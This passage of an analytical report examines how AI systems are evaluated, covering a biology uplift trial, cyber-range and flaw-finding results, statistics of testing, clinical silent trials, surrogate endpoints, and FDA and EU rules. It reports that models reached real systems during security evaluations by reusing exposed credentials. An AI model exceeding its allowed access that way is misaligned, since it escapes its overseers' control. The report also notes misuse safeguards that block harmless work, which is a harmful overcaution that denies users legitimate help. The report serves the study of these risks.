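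A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was probably modest. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

### What the trial could have missed

So few participants finished that the trial had little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the internet group's odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. Detecting that rise 80% of the time would take more than 300 people per group, by the same kind of calculation as for the Kenyan trial but with the one-sided test that Hong and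 colleagues used.

How to interpret the result depends on whether one measures uplift in percentage points or as a ratio. By a rough calculation, the true difference was probably between 9 points in favour of the internet group and 6 points in favour of the AI group, which rules out the 15-point increase forecasters expected. But AI could still have more than doubled the success rate, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. Even a doubling from a low base could matter when events are rare and very harmful.

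How participants used the models may also have limited the benefit. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows physical skills better.

The trial was also easier than the real situation in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or complete a whole project. A malicious beginner would not have these advantages, but could work for longer than eight weeks, use better tools or recruit someone with experience.

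The models in the trial are now old. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last few weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not make most beginners competent in the laboratory in 2025, but it is weak evidence of how much models from late 2026 would help.

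### A simulated network with no defenders

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out an attack by itself, so tests can measure more of the final task. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models try to break into them. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way to break in.

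Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building and securing the range, and its chief executive said they had expected it to hold for much longer. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an older, much weaker range. The AI Security Institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

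These results show a large and rapid increase in ability. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Success with the safeguards off shows what someone might do after getting around them, but not what a member of the public could do with the released model.

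The runs also provide little evidence of how often the models would succeed on other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which suggests a success rate of at least 74% on this network (the lower bound of a 95% interval). But all 12 runs used the same network, so for a company with a different network, the institute has tested only one example.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the highest level, Elite. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of the first three levels and none at Elite.

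Scoring can explain part of the contrast, because one failed step can spoil a whole run on a cyber range, much as one error can under the strict rule for marking differential diagnoses. If an attack has 32 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in only 3% of runs, while one that gets each right 99.5% of the time completes it in 85%. For an attacker who needs every step to work, that increase is real and not just an effect of the scoring rule.

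### Mythos and the search for software flaws

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It considered the model's ability to find flaws in software separately from its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measured the ability to exploit flaws, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Some earlier comparisons had found it little better than GPT-5.5, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks.

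It was less clear how much the model helped find flaws in practice. Selected organisations had used Mythos Preview to secure their software. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. A 3.6-fold rise in spending on the search could by itself explain the May increase, even if the new model found no more flaws per dollar than older ones.

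Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used other AI tools before that. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but curl may have had few left, in which case even a much better model would have found little. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

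The range result and Epoch AI's review are compatible, because a model can be much better than older models at breaking into a network without having as large a practical advantage in finding flaws, especially when the older models already find many of them.

### Attacks on real organisations

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates in September 2026, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

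The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses using software originally designed for testing defences, often with cheap open models. The NCSC said the tools gave them no new kind of ability, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The hardest tests are a poor measure of this kind of attack. Zero Energy tested whether the best models could break into a well-protected network, but real attacks rose because attackers used more modest abilities against poorly protected ones. A model that scores low on the hardest test may therefore still be useful to attackers.

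The NCSC gave no figure for the increase, and the count depends on which attacks organisations notice. Current attack tools are easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing from the count. It also doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without AI.

The testing itself has caused incidents. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber evaluations.

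### Why tests can exaggerate or understate danger

Tests exaggerate danger when they leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The AI Security Institute says its earlier cyber ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Suppose a model always completes a 32-step attack when there are no defenders. If a security team has a 5% chance of stopping it at each step, its success rate falls to 0.95³², or about 19%.

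An attacker may be able to try again, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 19% success rate, an attacker who tries ten similar companies has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one. The real chance could be lower, because a company that catches an attack can warn the others. But ten attempts would cost only about $1,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the Zero Energy test.

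A test that reports the average success rate can understate danger, because an attacker can often ignore nine failures if the tenth attempt works. The average is still the right measure for many beneficial uses, since a patient can't try ten treatments at once and keep only the one that works. Some cyber benchmarks already give models 12 or 16 attempts at each task and count one success as a pass, which makes their scores hard to compare with those from a single attempt.

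Tests can also understate danger through weak elicitation, which means that testers put too little effort into getting a model's best performance. The institute plots results against the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model processes, up to 100 million, because a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. Attackers can also build better tools after a test. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since their trial make fewer errors. A developer has to consider such later improvements before releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because the release can't be undone.

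### Precaution or evidence of uplift

Some people consider strong test results reason enough to act, even without proof that a particular model has made attacks more successful. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on all organisations to respond.

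Others want to know more about the tests before judging. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought it was unclear under what conditions Anthropic ran its tests and what part people played in them. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gives a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities.

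Much of this dispute depends on whether good evidence can arrive in time. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. A rule that required a completed trial before any restriction would leave each new model unrestricted for months. But researchers can measure uplift with harmless substitutes before a model's release, so asking for evidence of uplift doesn't mean waiting for a disaster.

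Safeguards against misuse can also hinder harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions but sometimes caught harmless requests. Because malicious users are presumably rare, most of the people affected may be harmless. For example, if one session in 10,000 were malicious and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, including every malicious one, only one trigger in 500 would be justified. According to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), Fable 5.1 also lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

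### The cost of each mistake

The right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous system without restrictions, and *B* the benefit lost by restricting a safe one. If *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous, and restrictions would prevent the harm, they are worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

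The costs in this table are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Diagnostic assistant in a clinic | Model that might help someone cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of releasing a dangerous system | 200: patients are harmed until the clinic withdraws it | 1,000,000: many people die |
| Cost of restricting a safe system | 100: patients miss out on better care | 1,000: researchers and defenders lose a useful tool |
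| Highest acceptable chance that it is dangerous | 33% | 0.1% |

The same trial result can therefore justify different decisions. Suppose a trial has a 73% chance of detecting a danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm, and it finds nothing. If the diagnostic assistant had a 40% chance of being dangerous before the trial, that chance falls to about 16%, which is low enough to release it. If the other model had a 1% chance, that falls to about 0.3%, which is still three times its acceptable level.

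This calculation supports stricter limits for catastrophic risks but can't determine how strict they should be. Nobody can measure *H* for an event that has never happened, and a large enough guess would justify almost any restriction. The calculation also assumes that restrictions work. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm, the acceptable chance of danger in the last column would rise from 0.1% to about 1%.

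Developers can also reduce the harm from unnecessary restrictions by giving vetted researchers access to Mythos and blocking certain requests in Fable, which loses less of the benefit than withholding the model from everyone. But restrictions on one company's best model don't affect open models that people can already download, and the NCSC found attackers using cheap ones.

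## How to evaluate a system before and during deployment

Hospitals, law firms and software companies can learn more about a system by testing it on their own patients, cases or code than by looking up its benchmark scores. There are four main ways to do this.

| Design | What it can show | Main cost | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial: the system runs on live cases, but nobody sees its output | Accuracy on current cases | Connecting the system to live data | Predicting blocked kidneys in infants |
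| Supervised pilot: a few people use it and a professional checks each output | Whether people use it, and common errors | Professionals' time | SHAKED in an emergency department |
| Randomised rollout: chance decides who gets it first | Effect on outcomes | Following up many people, and a delay for some of them | AI Consult in Kenya |
| Monitoring after release | Whether results get worse | Regular checks, for as long as the system is in use | Eye screening in India |

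### Silent trials

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 at first but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it on new patients without showing doctors the results. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and their images came in a different format. After the researchers corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of patients.

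A silent trial can also expose a test that relied on hindsight. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside medical records, warns that researchers sometimes choose test patients using facts that emerge only after the model would have made its prediction. For example, they might leave out patients who later moved to another hospital, but a live system makes its predictions before anyone knows who will move.

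A silent trial that runs for several months can show whether accuracy changes over time. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a London children's hospital silently ran a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The trial covered 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, and the researchers grouped the results by month.

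A silent trial can't show whether the system helps, because nobody acts on the output. It also doesn't suit a chatbot, because what a user types next depends on the chatbot's last answer. But AI Consult reads notes that officers write anyway, so it could run silently for the comparison group in the 2025 study. Similarly, a software team could run a coding agent on faults its programmers are already fixing, and a law firm could give a research tool questions its lawyers have already answered.

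Silent trials of medical AI still need an ethics review, though *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says they typically qualify for a faster one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and oversee AI, notes that these trials vary widely and have no formal guidance, so two hospitals' results for the same tool may not be comparable.

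### Pilots and randomised rollouts

A supervised pilot can reveal practical problems, such as the decline in SHAKED's use over four weeks, but pilots are usually too small to rule out rare harms. If *n* uses cause no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% interval). For example, after 300 uses without serious harm, the rate could still be as high as about one in 100.

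The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has started a larger scheme, the *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. Some manufacturers can supply devices that FDA has not authorised, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, while clinicians supervise the treatment. FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas of care. It suggests that they submit performance goals, a plan for analysing patient outcomes and a schedule for reporting harms. There are no results yet. FDA doesn't suggest a comparison group, and without one it will be hard to tell whether patients improved because of a device.

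A randomised rollout provides a comparison group. Most organisations cannot give everyone a new tool on the same day, so they can choose at random who gets it first and compare the two groups until the rest get it. The firms in Chen and Stratton's software study chose their own adoption dates, so the study's results depend on stronger assumptions. Following up outcomes can be expensive, but less so where an organisation already records them, as software teams do.

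When a tool acts only above a threshold, researchers can sometimes estimate its effect without randomising anyone. DEPLOYR mentions one such method, regression discontinuity. If a sepsis model triggers an alert at scores of 37 or higher, patients who score 36 and 37 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 37 trigger an alert. A clear difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. The method needs many patients near the threshold and can't show what alerts do for patients with much higher scores.

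### Monitoring and a rule for withdrawal

A system that worked at launch can get worse when its users, its inputs or the model behind it change. Monitoring is more useful if the organisation decides in advance what result would make it withdraw the system. Otherwise, staff who depend on the system may explain away each bad result.

Suppose a clinic normally finds serious errors in 2% of a tool's answers. Every month, doctors check 200 randomly chosen answers, and the clinic suspends the tool if they find nine or more serious errors. If the error rate stays at 2%, the clinic has about a 2% chance of suspending the tool by mistake in any month and a 22% chance over a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, it has a 67% chance of suspending the tool in the first month and an 89% chance within two. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

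This rule detects errors but not harm to patients. If outcomes also get worse, the cause could be the tool or a change in the patients. Keeping a small, randomly chosen group of clinicians without the tool would help to distinguish the two, and would keep some staff in practice at working without it in case the clinic had to withdraw it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire models, so it is unclear how often such rules exist or whether people follow them.

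### How medicine validates a substitute measure

Outcome trials are slow and expensive. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to measure something that comes earlier and correlates with the outcome. Medical researchers have long used such substitutes, called surrogate endpoints. For example, a trial of a blood pressure drug may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, which would take years to appear.

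Surrogates can be badly misleading. Around 1990, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors expected the drugs to save lives because irregular heartbeats were a known sign of higher risk, but two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed four criteria for a valid surrogate:

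1. The treatment changes the outcome.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, knowing who received the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the outcome, the fourth criterion is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

For a blood pressure drug, the fourth criterion means that treated and untreated people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a stroke. The heart drugs didn't meet it, because they increased deaths even though they made heartbeats more regular. A trial can show that the criterion isn't met but can't prove that it is, because a small trial may miss the treatment's other effects.

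The quality of a clinician's notes or treatment plan could be a surrogate in this sense, because researchers can record it for each patient. However, the Kenyan trial could not validate it as one, because the trial did not establish that AI Consult changed the rate of treatment failure, as the first criterion requires.

Prentice's criteria are hard to apply to a benchmark score because every patient in a trial's AI group gets the same model with the same score. A single trial therefore can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of using any AI.

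Another method, which compares many trials, suits benchmarks better. For each trial *j*, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *a*ⱼ, and on the outcome, *b*ⱼ. They then fit the line

*b*ⱼ = *α* + *γa*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ,

where *γ* is the change in outcome to expect for each unit of change in the surrogate and *e*ⱼ is what the line fails to explain. For a good surrogate, the points lie close to the line. The constant *α* should also be near zero, because a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate shouldn't change the outcome.

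For benchmarks, each trial would compare two models. The difference in their scores would be *a*ⱼ, and the difference in patients' outcomes would be *b*ⱼ. The line would show whether a larger gain in score brings a larger benefit, which is the change prediction.

### Why a handful of trials is too few

To validate a benchmark this way, researchers need several systems with both scores and measured outcomes. If the correlation between score and outcome is *r* across *n* systems, an approximate 95% interval is

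tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3)).

The table gives the interval when the observed correlation is 0.8.

| Number of systems | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |

With five systems, even a correlation of 0.8 can't rule out that higher-scoring systems do slightly worse. With three systems, the formula gives no interval. Adding patients to the existing trials doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because *n* is the number of systems. Five versions of one company's model provide less information than five unrelated models.

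Errors in measuring outcomes make the problem worse. Suppose the true odds ratios for different systems mostly lie between 0.65 and 1.17, and each system has one trial as precise as the Kenyan one. Even if the benchmark predicted the true effects perfectly, the correlation between its scores and the measured effects would average only about 0.66. Raising that average to 0.95 would require more than 110,000 patients in each trial.

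Trials in different countries also differ in staff, patients and usual care, so a model could look better because of where researchers tested it. Randomly assigning several models within the same clinics would avoid this problem. METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 is a small example of this approach in software.

Software is a better field than medicine in which to start testing whether benchmark scores predict outcomes, because twenty models can attempt the same issues and maintainers can judge the results within days. METR's merge study tested five models, and expanding it would mostly require more of the maintainers' time. In medicine, researchers could begin with outcomes that are more common than treatment failure and don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, such as whether a laboratory test confirms the diagnosis.

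### When a new model arrives before the results

The Kenyan trial began in April 2025, and its results came out 14 months later, when newer models had overtaken the one it tested. METR's time horizons for software tasks have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of

2^(14/3.6) ≈ 15

in 14 months. Medical ability need not have grown as fast, and nobody has measured it in the same way. But the trial clearly can't show how safe or accurate a current model's advice would be.

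Other findings stay valid for longer because they depend little on the model. About 2% of patients had a treatment failure without AI, a rate that depends on the clinics and their patients. A team planning a new trial can rely on what the first trial found about how busy officers are, when advice has to arrive and how to reach patients by phone.

Uptake is harder to classify. Officers fully followed about a fifth of the red alerts, and a better model won't necessarily change that, since reviewers already considered 91.8% of the alerts safe and appropriate. In the earlier rough calculation, if all of them had been, the failures prevented would rise only from about 1.3 to 1.4 per 1,000 patients. A new model could help much more if it detected problems that the old one missed, or if officers trusted it enough to follow more of its advice. But more trust could also make officers less likely to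 catch its remaining errors.

A clinic that wants to replace the model can therefore avoid repeating the whole evaluation. It can run the new model silently alongside the old one and have doctors compare the two models' advice on the same visits without knowing which model wrote it. If the new advice is at least as good and alerts appear about as often, the old evidence on workflow still applies. If the new model triggers three times as many alerts or starts ordering tests by itself, the clinic needs at least a new pilot.

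Researchers could also test a policy for choosing models instead of a single model. Some clinics could use whichever model had most recently passed a fixed set of checks, while others worked without AI. The trial would show whether the policy helped patients, but not how much each model contributed. The results would remain relevant as long as the models that passed the checks were of similar quality.

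### US rules for medical AI

The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US law excludes from this category some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for the advice. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices with AI, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology. None appeared to use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Doctors already use generative tools that lack this authorisation, such as OpenEvidence.

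Most of the authorised devices went through 510(k), a process for moderate-risk products in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance tests, and generally doesn't require proof that patients do better. Devices in the highest risk class need clinical evidence.

A change to an authorised device can require a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid this for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance what they will modify and how they will check the result. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final, non-binding guidance on such plans for AI. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also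 covers when a change still needs a new submission.

These plans suit a company that retrains its own scan reader better than one whose product depends on another company's language model. The second company may not know when the model will be updated or what will change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

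That question comes from a discussion paper that the FDA published on 18 August 2026, which outlines an approach to generative AI modelled on how doctors qualify. A system would first take a kind of board exam, which DHInsights says would cover clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and how well the system generalises. It would then go through "clinical confirmation". According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, this could mean testing on past patients' data, a silent trial, standardised patient interactions, review by clinicians or a prospective study. Eglovitch reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) that these tests would have to cover the finished product, not just the underlying model.

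This approach fits the evidence on benchmarks fairly well because it would require more than a high exam score. Testing the finished product also matters, since the same model can do much better or worse depending on the software around it. But the FDA has not decided how large the clinical studies should be or what they should measure. The approach could be demanding or lenient depending on which methods the FDA accepts, because a test on past patients' data would not show how clinicians respond to the system.

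The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a regulatory expert, says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade. This approach would work best for errors that appear quickly and are easy to count, and worst for harm that takes years to appear.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI guidance is among FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

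### The EU AI Act

Among specific uses of AI, "high-risk" systems carry the heaviest duties under the EU AI Act. These include AI safety components of products, such as those in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The Act also lists systems that prioritise emergency patients and those that help judges interpret the law. A law firm's own research tool or an ordinary coding assistant generally isn't listed.

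Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require a minimum score on any benchmark or a randomised trial.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament approved a delay on 16 June 2026, and *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates.

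| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for standalone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | August 2028 |

The delay left the main high-risk duties unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers these duties excessive and argues that the EU only gained time. The extra time could help if companies and hospitals use it to collect outcome data, but the delay doesn't require them to.

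### The case for using benchmarks anyway

Benchmarks are cheap and fast. A team can run MedQA on a new model the day it is released, while an outcome trial takes a year or more. Benchmarks also screen out weak systems, so trials and their patients can be reserved for more promising ones. If a system works, waiting for better evidence delays its benefits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber represents companies that make such tools, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is sound.

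The first two points are good reasons to begin with benchmarks but weaker reasons to rely on them alone. As more systems pass a benchmark, a pass becomes less informative about any one of them. Further testing doesn't have to mean a 14-month trial, since a silent trial or a review of 200 answers can take weeks.

Whether a trial is worth the delay depends on how likely the system is to work and how long the trial's findings stay relevant. Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of preventing five bad outcomes a year per 1,000 patients and a 40% chance of causing five. If every clinic adopts it at once and never learns which is true, the expected benefit is one bad outcome prevented per 1,000 patients each year. If half the patients get the tool in a one-year trial and clinics then keep it only if it works, the expected benefit is 0.5 in the first year and 3 in each later year. The trial is the better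 choice if its findings stay relevant for more than three months after it ends.

If the tool had a 90% chance of working, immediate adoption would prevent four bad outcomes a year on average, while the trial would prevent two in the first year and 4.5 a year after that. The trial would come out ahead only if its findings stayed relevant for more than four years after it ended, which is unlikely for a language model. So the argument against waiting for a trial is strong when there is already good evidence that a system helps. A high benchmark score alone can't justify an estimate like 90% until researchers have compared scores with outcomes for many systems.

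The example assumes that the trial gives the right answer, which a small one may not, and that clinics can't learn anything without it. Good monitoring would reduce the advantage of a trial by catching some harm early, though it is much better at detecting obvious errors than small changes in how many patients recover.
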